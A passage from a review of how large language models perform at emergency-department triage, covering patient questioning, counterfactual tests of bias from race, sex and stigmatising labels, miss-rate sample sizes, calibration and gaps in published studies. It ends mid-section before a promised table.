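The models performed similarly at first, each obtaining 19% to 20% of the facts that the patient could report after two rounds and 53% to 54% after six. Their results diverged only after they had asked the obvious questions. By round ten, the open model GLM-4.7-Flash had obtained 68.0% of the facts, GPT-5.6 66.1% and Claude Fable 5 63.9%, while the two weakest models had stopped at 58.1%.

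This measure counts every fact equally, but a triage nurse has little time and mostly wants answers that could change the triage level. The records contained roughly seven facts per patient about home medicines alone, so a model could raise its score a good deal by asking for a full list of medicines, even from a patient with a twisted ankle.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the answers carried information about urgency. They trained a simple statistical classifier on other patients' records and had it predict the ESI level from the facts disclosed so far. By round ten it was right 59% of the time, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common level. Later turns can therefore make a grade more accurate, at least for a program that has learned from labelled cases how this hospital assigns levels.

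In a second test, the eleven models graded severity from completed dialogues. Claude Fable 5 did best, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.517, but still under-triaged 41% of the patients. GPT-5.6 scored 0.400. GLM-4.7-Flash, which had drawn out the most facts, scored 0.052 and under-triaged 62%, so being good at questioning evidently does not make a model good at grading. No clinicians graded these dialogues, so it is unclear how much better anyone could have done from the text alone.

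*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* tested GPT-5.2 as a triage tool for patients and also found questioning to be a relative weakness. Two critical care doctors rated it 5.18 out of 6 for asking enough questions, its lowest mark, and 5.98 for clarity. The simulated patient it interviewed was easy to question, expressing uncertainty in only 0.8% of replies. A second tool in the study asked yes-or-no questions, and its simulated patient answered "no" whenever the record did not mention a symptom. If a doctor had never written down whether a patient's chest pain spread to the back, the simulated patient would say it did not. In a real emergency, a tool that treats unrecorded symptoms as absent could rule out the correct diagnosis.

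### A model alone and a person using one

Simulated patients pass on what they know when asked, but Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual source at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each person read up to two of ten scenarios, written as if the reader were the patient, then chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

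The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often the models answered correctly on their own, and how often they mentioned a relevant condition at some point in a conversation with a participant.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: right course of action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Model alone: names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
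| Model with a participant: mentions a relevant condition | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

The people using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs. The chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group, and both groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

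Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 69% of conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

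The second loss was larger. Of the 69% of people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, at most about half could have included one in their final answer because of it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions listed in the final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

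Sometimes the advice itself was wrong. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions or state their advice more firmly. The participants were also not ill. Someone with real chest pain can notice things that no scenario mentions, but may be too frightened to describe them well. The models themselves were only moderately good at choosing an action, so better communication alone would not have sent every patient to the right place.

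Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in place of the participants. These simulated users chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the rates for real people. The simulated users' results for each scenario only weakly predicted how often real people chose the right action, and did not predict how often they named a relevant condition. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore overestimate how well it works and miss the illnesses on which real users make mistakes.

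## Effects of details that should not change the urgency

Patients' messages and nurses' notes contain more than symptoms. They may mention that someone has no home, comes to the hospital often or "insists" on being in pain. A counterfactual test measures whether such details change a model's judgement. The researcher keeps the clinical facts, changes one other detail and asks the model again. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, write the requirement as

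$$f(x, d_1) = f(x, d_2)$$

where $f$ is the triage level the model assigns, $x$ stands for the clinical facts, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two versions of the other detail.

### One patient with one detail changed

An invented patient, a man of 58, has had a tight chest for an hour and is sweating. These symptoms suggest a heart attack, which puts him at level 2. A tester then adds that he has no health insurance and changes nothing else. If the model now answers level 3, it has rated him less urgent because of a detail that doesn't make a heart attack less likely.

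Changing his age to 19 could reasonably change the urgency, because heart attacks are rare at that age. Changing the sex of the ESI handbook's 28-year-old with abdominal pain and a late period would rule out an ectopic pregnancy. A model that graded both versions of either case the same could be ignoring medical evidence. Lee and colleagues still count any change in grade with sex or race as bias, on the grounds that ESI has no separate rules for them, but they acknowledge that sex can justify a different grade.

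Many social details are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant to urgency. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 220 emergency visits with 32 details that were meant to be irrelevant to the ESI level. Each detail had a favourable and an unfavourable wording, and for three quarters of the details the two wordings led to significantly different average levels. But the list includes a hospital discharge within the past two weeks and fear of a partner, either of which could reasonably worry a nurse.

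Some details moved the grade in the same direction however Zhang worded them. Zhang takes this as a sign that the model reacts to words without understanding them. But Zhang compared the results with a record that had no added sentence, so a neutral remark about the weather might have had the same effect.

### A label on the patient who later got worse

Emergency physician Philip Jarrett and colleagues used patients' outcomes to judge whether a change did harm. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how they took records from Stanford Medicine and the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and paired patients who had looked about equally urgent on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open models chose which patient in each pair should have priority. Given only clinical information, all three did well above chance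 at picking the patient who later deteriorated.

The researchers then added a detail to that patient's summary and asked again. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the choice away from the sicker patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The frequent-visitor description did some harm in every model and at both hospitals.

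These are the highest rates for any model and hospital, so the typical effect was smaller. The patients in each pair were also deliberately similar, and a small influence changes more decisions between similar patients than between one with a heart attack and one with a sprained ankle.

Giving frequent visitors lower priority may be right on average. Suppose 10% of occasional visitors with a given set of symptoms deteriorate, but only 6% of frequent visitors do. A model that had learned this would be right to rank frequent visitors slightly lower. It would still do badly in this test, because the researchers attached the frequent-visitor label to patients they already knew would deteriorate. We would need the real rates of deterioration among frequent visitors to tell whether the label misleads a model overall. Even so, a model that discounts the same patients as the staff do would be a poor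 second opinion.

Stigmatising versions of a detail also did more harm than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, some of the paired phrases differ in content as well as tone. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which describes a patient with different medical risks. Another contrasts a patient "with multiple chronic conditions" with one who has made 17 visits in a year. The neutral phrase in that pair mentions illnesses that could raise the patient's priority, which may explain part of the gap.

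In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) controlled the facts more tightly, although they tested treatment choices rather than urgency. They wrote one case each of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia (a condition of widespread pain), then reworded up to 21 phrases in stigmatising language without changing vital signs or test results. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" on it. All nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to choose less intensive care when given the stigmatising versions.

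Rewording one sentence had a measurable effect, and rewording more sentences had a larger one. Phrases that cast doubt on the patient's account changed treatment the most. The patient's name, age, sex and race had far smaller effects than the wording. The scoring treats more care as better care, which is debatable when the top score for sickle cell pain goes to the largest dose of a strong opioid, but this scoring method doesn't explain why the dose changed with the tone.

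So a model can recognise severity and still give more weight to a social cue. Jarrett's models had enough information to choose the sicker patient, but sometimes stopped choosing that patient once the label appeared. Models could plausibly learn both behaviours from general text, since the writing that links symptoms to danger also records which patients doctors doubted. This is an inference, because neither study traced the effect to particular training data.

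### Race and sex in combination

Lee and colleagues started from 205 emergency patients in the public sample of MIMIC-IV and dropped those with mostly missing data. They gave each remaining patient 12 profiles, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, which made 2,280 scenarios. They first reported this work in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (2025).

The table shows the average ESI level that each of seven models assigned. The last column gives the number of patients, inferred from the published averages. For instance, every average for Claude 3 Sonnet matches a whole number divided by 42, which suggests 42 patients.

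| Model | White men | Black women | Largest gap between any two profiles | Patients implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.52 | 2.48 | 0.06 | 190 |
| o3-mini | 2.86 | 2.87 | 0.07 | 190 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 2.86 | 0.08 | 190 |
| GPT-4o | 3.05 | 3.02 | 0.30 | 44 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.10 | 2.52 | 0.57 | 42 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.78 | 2.33 | 0.63 | 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.05 | 2.58 | 0.66 | 65 |

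GPT-4o-mini had the widest gap, between Native Hawaiian women (2.38) and white men (3.05). A gap that size would arise if changing the patients' race and sex moved about two in three of them up one level. Three models graded women as significantly more urgent than men. Llama's differences by race were statistically significant but tiny.

For all four models with large gaps, the averages seem to be based on a minority of the patients. If those were mostly patients whose level changed with the profile, the gaps overstate the effect on a typical patient.

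Gemini and o3-mini showed no significant effect of sex, race or the two combined. White men had the least urgent average in three of the seven models, and in one of those they tied with Asian men. These results do not support the article's claims that every model was biased and that white men consistently ranked last.

Changing the patient's sex can also involve more than one cue. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) added invented first names to real emergency records, swapped the patient's gender, and tested the effects of the name and the gender word separately in two models. In DeepSeek-V3.1, changing the gender word alone tilted the results towards one sex, with a ratio of 1.57, where 1 means no tilt. In Gemini 3 Flash, changing the gender word alone gave a ratio of 1.00, and the tilt appeared only when the name changed too, so a test that changed only the gender word would have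 missed it.

Changing a patient's gender could change the grade DeepSeek gave that patient, but comparing average accuracy between the sexes could have missed this effect. Measured against hospital admission, DeepSeek's grades were almost equally well calibrated for men and women, with a gap of 0.013.

### Income, housing and sexuality

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 emergency vignettes. Nine other models answered four questions about each one, including whether the case was urgent, first without a social label and then with each of 23 labels.

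Urgency changed less than the other answers. Llama 3.1 70B scored urgency 2.7% higher for Black and Native American patients than for the unlabelled version, and Gemma 2 9B scored it 3.0% higher for homeless patients. These three results are weak evidence by themselves, because nine models and 23 labels gave 207 urgency comparisons, and up to about ten could be significant by chance alone. With all nine models combined, Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients were each 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely to get an "urgent" answer.

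The final version, published in 2025, used 1,000 cases and 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* The effects went in the same direction as in the earlier version. Models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that these patterns held after correction for the number of comparisons, and that some LGBTQIA+ groups received mental health recommendations about six to seven times as often as other groups. Models also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

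A higher urgency grade does not always benefit the patient, because it can lead to unnecessary procedures. A doctor who has been told to consider a patient's mental health may also be slower to look for a blood clot.

### Why some tests find no effect

In *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, researchers added "White" or "Black" to 45 vignettes, and Lee and colleagues report that the labels did not affect GPT-4's performance. A test of that size could easily miss a small effect. If a label changed 3% of answers, a test of 45 vignettes would still have a 25% chance of showing no change.

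Even a few changes would not have been convincing. If a changed answer is equally likely to move up or down by chance, the probability that $k$ changes all go the same way is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability that all of them would go the same way by chance is 6.3% for five changes and 3.1% for six. The smallest result that would be significant at the usual 5% threshold is therefore six of the 45 answers (13%) changing, all in one direction. A 3% effect would change only about one of the 45 answers, compared with about 30 in 1,000 vignettes. The study also scored each answer only as correct or incorrect, so a change from one wrong level to another would not count. The null result for race and sex in ChatGPT Health is similarly weak because it came from only 60 vignettes.

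The measured effect of a detail also depends on which cases are tested. Suppose a model puts patients at level 2 when it estimates their risk at more than 50%, and a label lowers its estimates by 5 percentage points. A patient at 90% stays at level 2, while one at 53% drops to level 3. The label will therefore change few ratings in a test made up of clear emergencies and more in one made up of borderline patients. With ChatGPT Health, for example, friends' remarks measurably affected only the edge cases.

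Jarrett and colleagues found no consistent harm from adding race, language or insurance status. Sample size can't explain this result, but the direction of the effect might. They added each detail to the patient who later got worse, so a model that rated Black patients as more urgent would have made better choices. This result is compatible with the upward shifts that Omar and Lee reported, and it doesn't show that the models ignored race.

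### How the shifts compare with human triage

Nurses' grades tend to differ by race in the opposite direction. In *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) examined 249,829 visits to seven American emergency departments. Black and Hispanic patients tended to get less urgent ESI levels than white patients. Yet doctors then evaluated them more intensively than white patients with the same main symptoms, which suggests that nurses had underestimated how much care they needed. Zhang reports that in the 5.3 million Californian visits, nurses were 41% more likely to under-triage Black men than white women. In *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints*, Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues (2023) point out that lower grades can mean longer waits and worse outcomes.

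In Omar's and Lee's tests, a "Black" label tended to raise models' urgency grades where it had a clear effect. If models simply copied human triage, the label should lower them. Lee and colleagues suggest that post-training meant to make models safer may have overcorrected, but they did not test this. The effects of stigmatising labels are more consistent with copying, since staff also tend to take patients they call "frequent flyers" less seriously.

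The sizes of the effects in nurses and models are harder to compare, because studies of nurses compare different patients, who may differ in ways the records don't show, while a counterfactual test compares a patient with an altered copy. A direct comparison would give nurses and models the same altered cases. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) did something similar with clinicians and five models, using treatment and referral questions. With gender removed from the text, clinicians averaged 83.5% correct, GPT-4o 82.8% and DeepSeek 55.4%. Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, so these figures don't measure how often removing gender changed an answer.

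### Attempts to remove the effect

Asking a model to reason before it answers has helped in two studies. In Lee and colleagues' test, the largest gap between profiles fell from 0.66 to 0.22 levels in GPT-4o-mini and from 0.57 to 0.14 in Claude 3 Sonnet. However, the averages imply that the two models were tested on 129 and 136 patients with reasoning, but 65 and 42 without it, so some of the improvement may come from the difference in patients.

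Reasoning may also reduce accuracy. When Lee and colleagues added the ESI guidelines and step-by-step reasoning to GPT-4o's prompt, its agreement with the triage levels nurses assigned in MIMIC-IV fell from a QWK of 0.562 to 0.386. QWK barely changed on the handbook's cases or on Korean records that experts had checked, so errors in the nurses' labels may account for part of the fall.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. More reasoning reduced the effect of stigmatising language but did not remove it, and helped less as the number of stigmatising phrases grew. Having the model rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding worked less well than reasoning. In Omar and colleagues' final study, changing the prompt reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

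Hiding race and sex from the model would remove information that matters in some cases, such as the sex of a patient with a possible ectopic pregnancy. Hiding race may also fail to remove its effect, because other details carry some of the same information. Zhang found that white patients were more likely than Black patients at the same triage level to arrive by ambulance, and that GPT-4o-mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. Deleting race from the record would not remove this advantage for white patients.

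## Measuring how many emergencies a model misses

ChatGPT Health's headline miss rate of 52% was based on only four vignettes. Before testing a model, a hospital that wants a reliable miss rate has to decide who will use the model's answers, which version to test, what counts as an emergency, which patients to include and how many misses to accept.

### The use, the version and the pass mark

The intended use determines what information the model should receive. A tool that checks a nurse's grades can be given the patient's vital signs, but one that advises people at home usually can't. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* tested GPT-5.2 as a tool for patients at home, but compared its answers with ESI levels from nurses who had the vital signs and could see the patient, so some of the disagreement was unavoidable.

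The tester then fixes the model version, the prompt and the settings. The settings matter as well as the model's name, because Yamin and colleagues found that how readily a model sent patients to hospital changed with how much reasoning it was set to do. A model version can also become unavailable before a test is repeated. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* reports that Grok-3 and Grok-4 were no longer available through the service it used when the researchers tried in August 2026 to repeat requests that had failed in March.

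The pass mark is the highest miss rate the hospital will accept, so it means little without a definition of a miss. In a set of 10,030 hospital records, GPT-5.2 rated 67.1% of the most urgent patients (level 1) as less urgent than they were, but its miss rate for this group falls to 1.9% if only ratings two or more levels too low count as misses. Its under-triage rate across all patients was 13.1%, which doesn't show how often it under-triaged level-1 patients.

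*IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test for Nigerian primary care, reports a strict score and a lenient one, which accepts "refer today" for a patient who needs referral now. The benchmark labels a model as biased towards downgrading if its strict sensitivity is below 50% and its lenient sensitivity is more than 30 percentage points higher. A hospital should decide what counts as a missed emergency before it sees any results, so that it isn't tempted to pick the definition that makes the model look better.

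### What counts as an emergency

A tester can take the reference standard from the recorded triage level, a panel of clinicians or what later happened to the patient, and each source has its own bias.

| Reference standard | What it records | Main sources of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Triage level on record | What staff decided with the patient in front of them | Staff errors and local habits |
| Panel of clinicians | A considered judgement from the written record | Missing details, disagreement, and hindsight if the panel knows the outcome |
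| Later outcome, such as intensive care or death | What happened to the patient | Treatment that prevented the outcome, other illnesses, and local admission practice |

A model that gave every patient the same triage level as the Californian nurses did would score 100% when graded against those levels, but it would miss about a third of the patients who needed critical interventions.

Panels can correct such errors, but their members disagree. In the psychiatric study, 50 clinicians graded 112 vignettes on a four-level scale, and pairs of clinicians who graded the same vignette agreed 63% of the time. Only 62 of the vignettes received the same grade from at least three quarters of the clinicians who graded them. The chatbots missed 5.5% of emergencies when judged by the researchers' labels and 8.1% when judged by the clinicians'.

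Outcomes can miss emergencies that were treated well, even though they seem more objective. Suppose 20 patients arrive with severe allergic reactions, and all of them get epinephrine in time and go home. If "emergency" means a case that ended in intensive care or death, a model would be scored as raising 20 false alarms for flagging them all, and as making no mistakes for sending them all to the waiting room. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* rejected later outcomes as its main standard partly for this reason.

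Counting urgent treatment as well as bad outcomes helps identify emergencies. Wong and Wong, for example, included emergency surgery in their definition of life-threatening illness. They also recorded unplanned transfers to intensive care within 72 hours, return visits within 72 hours that ended in admission, and deaths within 7 days. But treatment can depend on the triage level, and ten of the 236 patients in their test had no outcome to count because they left without being seen.

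The most defensible main standard for what counts as an emergency is probably the judgement of a panel that sees only what was known on arrival. Treatments and outcomes can serve as a second check, since the panel may have been wrong if a patient whose condition it judged minor dies two days later.

### Which patients, and which account of them

To count false alarms, a tester needs a realistic mix of patients, which comes from including everyone who arrives over a fixed period. The 10,030 cases used to test GPT-5.2 can't show how often it would raise a false alarm for a patient with a minor problem, because all of those patients had been admitted to hospital and only 43 were at level 4 or 5.

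Consecutive visits include few rare illnesses, so a tester also needs a separate set of rare and atypical cases. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* ran GPT-5.2 20 times on each of five cases of thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare disorder in which small clots form throughout the body. The model named it as the most likely diagnosis in 6 of 100 runs. This is a hard test because doctors usually need blood results to make the diagnosis. The ESI level the model chose most often was still correct in three of the five cases. In four cases of a more familiar emergency, a blood clot in the lung, the model put the correct diagnosis first in 44 of 80 runs, but its most common ESI level was correct in only one case. Results for rare cases should be kept separate from the main miss rate because the tester chose how many to include.

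The text given to the model also has to be something that could have been written when the patient arrived. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four language models different accounts of the same 1,053 emergency admissions and asked for the diagnosis. The models were right 25.4% of the time with an account based on the triage record and the patient's earlier medical history, 39.7% with a summary of the kind that test builders write from discharge notes, and 45.3% with the history in the discharge note itself.

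Deleting the names of diseases lowered all the scores but left the gaps unchanged. Words such as "melena" (black stools from internal bleeding) still pointed to the answer. The gap may not all come from hindsight, since patients may have mentioned such symptoms on arrival. MIMIC-IV contains no bedside notes from emergency doctors, so the study could not separate hindsight from what patients reported on arrival, and Zhu and colleagues call the gap an upper bound on the effect of hindsight.

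### How many emergencies a test needs

Suppose a hospital will accept a miss rate of at most 5%. If a model's true miss rate is $m$, the probability that it misses none of $n$ independent emergencies is $(1-m)^n$. For the test to rule out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence, a model that misses 5% must have no more than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

$$0.95^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

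The test therefore needs 59 emergencies with no misses. If 2% of visits are emergencies, that takes about 2,950 consecutive visits. The number of emergencies in that many visits will vary by chance, so the tester should plan to continue until there are 59.

A test that uses 59 emergencies and allows no misses would fail many good models. A model that misses only 2% of emergencies has a 30% chance of getting all 59 right. A larger test can allow a few misses and still rule out a miss rate above 5%.

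| Misses allowed | Emergencies needed | Visits needed if 2% are emergencies | Chance that a model with a true miss rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,950 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 4,650 | 44% |
| 6 | 234 | 11,700 | 81% |

Few published tests come close to these numbers. In a Hong Kong test, DeepSeek-V3 put none of the 13 patients with life-threatening illness in the slow queue, but a model that misses 20% of such patients would also miss none of 13 about one time in 18.

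A precise estimate also requires the emergencies to be independent. The 15 psychiatric chatbots missed 23 emergencies in 415 trials, but those trials used only 28 emergency vignettes. The study's interval for the true miss rate, which allows for this repetition, runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. If every trial were a separate patient, the interval would be roughly 4% to 8%. Asking more chatbots about the same vignettes would do little to narrow the study's interval.

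### The cost of false alarms

A model can achieve a low miss rate by raising many alarms. In 10,000 visits, of which 200 (2%) are emergencies, a model with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity would find 190 emergencies and miss 10. It would also raise 1,470 false alarms in the other 9,800 visits, so only 11% of its alarms would be real. The table compares this model with one that raises fewer alarms, with 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and with a program that never raises an alarm.

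| Alarm | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 85% specificity | 10 | 1,470 | 85.2% |
| 70% sensitivity, 97% specificity | 60 | 294 | 96.5% |
| Never goes off | 200 | 0 | 98.0% |

Ranking the three models by accuracy puts them in the wrong order for anyone worried about missed emergencies. AUROC doesn't help choose between the first two either, because they could be the same model with two different cut-offs.

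The first alarm finds 50 more emergencies than the second but raises 1,176 more false alarms, or about 24 for each extra emergency. It is therefore better only if missing an emergency is more than about 24 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

The same reasoning sets the cut-off for a single patient. If the patient has a probability $p$ of being an emergency, sending them home has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}}$. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

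$$p > \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm, a doctor should send a patient to hospital when the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A doctor following this rule would send many patients who probably do not need to go.

Models apply some cut-off for referral even if nobody chooses one. Yamin and colleagues compared models' probability estimates with their recommendations to infer how heavily each model seemed to weight a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral. This weighting varied widely between models. Telling GPT-5-mini that a miss was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it sent to hospital by roughly half, without increasing unnecessary referrals. The Claude models also shifted in the requested direction, but by less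 than the instructions implied. The emergencies in that comparison came from the four ChatGPT Health vignettes, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

In results from Hong Kong, whether nurses or a model did better depended on how the two kinds of error were weighted. Wong and Wong calculated a harm score that gave 2 points for putting a patient with a serious but not life-threatening illness in the slow queue, and 1 point for putting a mildly ill patient in a faster one. The nurses scored 19.5 points per 100 patients, slightly better than the 20.4 for DeepSeek-V3 without the local guideline. If the first error had counted 3 points instead of 2, DeepSeek-V3 without the guideline would have scored better than the nurses. The version with the guideline and stored cases scores best with either weight.

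### When a stated probability can be trusted

The cut-off formula works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 9% of the patients it gives a 9% chance of having an emergency do have one. If a model assigns a 5% chance to every patient in a group where 20% have emergencies, a 9% cut-off will miss every emergency in that group.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration in five models, four of them general-purpose. At 135 points in 62 cases, each model gave probabilities for four actions: asking for more information, self-care, non-urgent care and urgent care. The average gap between a model's confidence in its top choice and its accuracy ranged from 13 to 32 percentage points.

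A model can have a small gap without being able to tell patients apart. A baseline that ignored the patient and always gave each of the four actions its frequency in other cases had a gap of about 1 point. The Brier score is a better guide because it also depends on how well a model tells patients apart. It is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the right answer (1 for the correct action, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The baseline scored 0.730. Four of the models scored between 0.610 and 0.667, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than the baseline, at 0.793.

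A hospital can work around poor calibration by choosing the cut-off from its own cases. Yamin and colleagues suggest having clinicians review a modest sample and picking the cut-off with the lowest total cost. This works if the model ranks patients well, even if its probabilities are too high or too low. But the hospital must then measure the miss rate on different patients. When You and colleagues chose cut-offs that kept false alarms below 10% on one set of cases, the false-alarm rates on new cases were 15% and 16%. Those alarms were requests for more information, not emergency referrals, but an emergency cut-off can also perform worse on new cases.

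### Repeats, rewordings and languages

A model can give different answers to the same question. Over 20 runs on each of 40 cases, GPT-5.2 gave its most common ESI level 85% of the time on average. If a tester scores only the most common answer, a case that the model grades correctly in 17 runs and as not urgent enough in 3 counts as a success. The miss rate should count every run, because a real patient would be assessed on the basis of only one.

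A triage tool can give consistent answers that are wrong. The yes-or-no tool in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, which used a statistical model to set the ESI level, gave the same level in all 20 runs of every case. But it under-triaged 29.8% of patients in the larger set, more than twice GPT-5.2's rate.

Rewording a question can change a model's answers much more often than repeating it. In a study by You and colleagues, one model was asked in two formats whether it had enough information to recommend care. Repeating the identical request changed 1 or 2 of the 135 decisions, depending on the format, while rewording it changed 15 or 17. Testers should therefore report how many individual answers change as well as the average, as with the counterfactual tests of social details.

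The answer format needs the same check. In the psychiatric study, the chatbots caught 94.4% of emergencies when they had to choose a level and 96.2% when they answered in a sentence. But for the four ChatGPT Health emergencies, changing the wording and format tripled the miss rate. No general correction for format is possible, so the test should use the format that patients or nurses will see.

The language of a message can change a model's advice even when its severity rating barely changes. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) described a persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash 30 times in each of six languages. The average severity score in every language was between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10, but the model recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic and in none in Japanese or Hindi. Adding a Tokyo location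 to the English message cut the rate to 6.7%, which suggests that the model was inferring the patient's location from the language. Some variation could be sensible, since people reach urgent care differently in different countries, but a Japanese speaker in Chicago would get advice meant for Japan. The experiment used only one set of symptoms.

*LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) found similar instability across 100 crisis scenarios translated into 29 languages. People judged urgency consistently across languages, but models' ratings of the same scenario sometimes ranged from "not urgent" to "critical". *Script Gap* (2025) found that triage results for messages in Indian languages also differed between native script and the Roman letters that many people type in.

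The risk also depends on the model. On the medical questions in *HealMed* (2026), commercial models averaged 79% to 84% in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, while no open or specialised medical model averaged more than 60%. Results in English are little evidence of how models perform in such languages, and more than 80% of the 65 studies reviewed in *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) used English data.

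### Cases the model may have seen before

If a model's training text included the test cases and their answers, its score partly measures memory. The vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study are in a public archive, so the training text of any model trained since could include them. Access to MIMIC-IV is restricted, but text derived from it circulates widely.

*EarlyDx* (2026) tested two commercial models for memorised MIMIC text. The researchers cut radiology reports in half, had the models continue them, and compared each continuation with the real second half and, to control for stock phrases, with an unrelated report. A small fraction of the 10-token (word-piece) sequences matched the real text, and none matched the unrelated report. The longest match was 12 tokens, which is short enough to be a standard phrase.

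That is too little to show memorisation, but no outside test can rule out that a model has seen the records, because training on a text can change a model's answers even if the model cannot recite it. The safest test cases are a hospital's unpublished records of visits made after the model's training ended.

### What published studies leave out

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, October 2026) is a meta-analysis of studies of triage technology from 2010 to 2025 that used real patients. It included 27 studies but could combine the results of only four, all on predicting critical illness or deterioration in adults. The pooled AUROC was 0.874, and a similar system in a new hospital could be expected to score between 0.80 and 0.92.

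These four studies appeared between 2018 and 2021 and tested purpose-built prediction models, so the pooled figure is not evidence about general-purpose language models. The gaps in reporting are more relevant. Most of the studies did not give sensitivity and specificity together at a stated cut-off, so a reader can't calculate how many emergencies a hospital would miss or how many false alarms its staff would face. Many also lacked calibration results or a test at another hospital. Ashour and colleagues judged the risk of bias in 14 prediction-model studies to be low in one, unclear in seven and high in six, mainly because of how the researchers had analysed their data.

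Other reviews found similar gaps. *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage* adds that few studies checked whether performance was consistent across age groups, sexes or other illnesses. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* warns that one study's near-perfect AUROC of 0.991 may reflect overfitting or leaked answers, though it gives no proof of either.

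For the few studies that reported a cut-off, Ashour and colleagues estimated that AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. If the low ends of the two ranges belong together, and the high ends too, there would be three or four more false alarms for each extra patient found. That would be a worthwhile trade-off for most emergency departments, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how common critical illness is, and nobody has observed the gain in practice.

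## Trials, rules and monitoring for clinical use

Estimates of how many more emergencies a hospital would catch with an AI tool assume that staff respond predictably to its alarms. In practice, staff may trust the tool too much, ignore it, or work differently because of it, and a test on old records can't show these effects.

### How staff can change a tool's results

Suppose 100 patients have emergencies, and a nurse working alone would catch 66 of them, about the rate in the Californian departments. On old records, a tool flags 80 of the 100, of which the nurse would have caught 60 and missed 20. The table shows how many emergencies the two would catch together.

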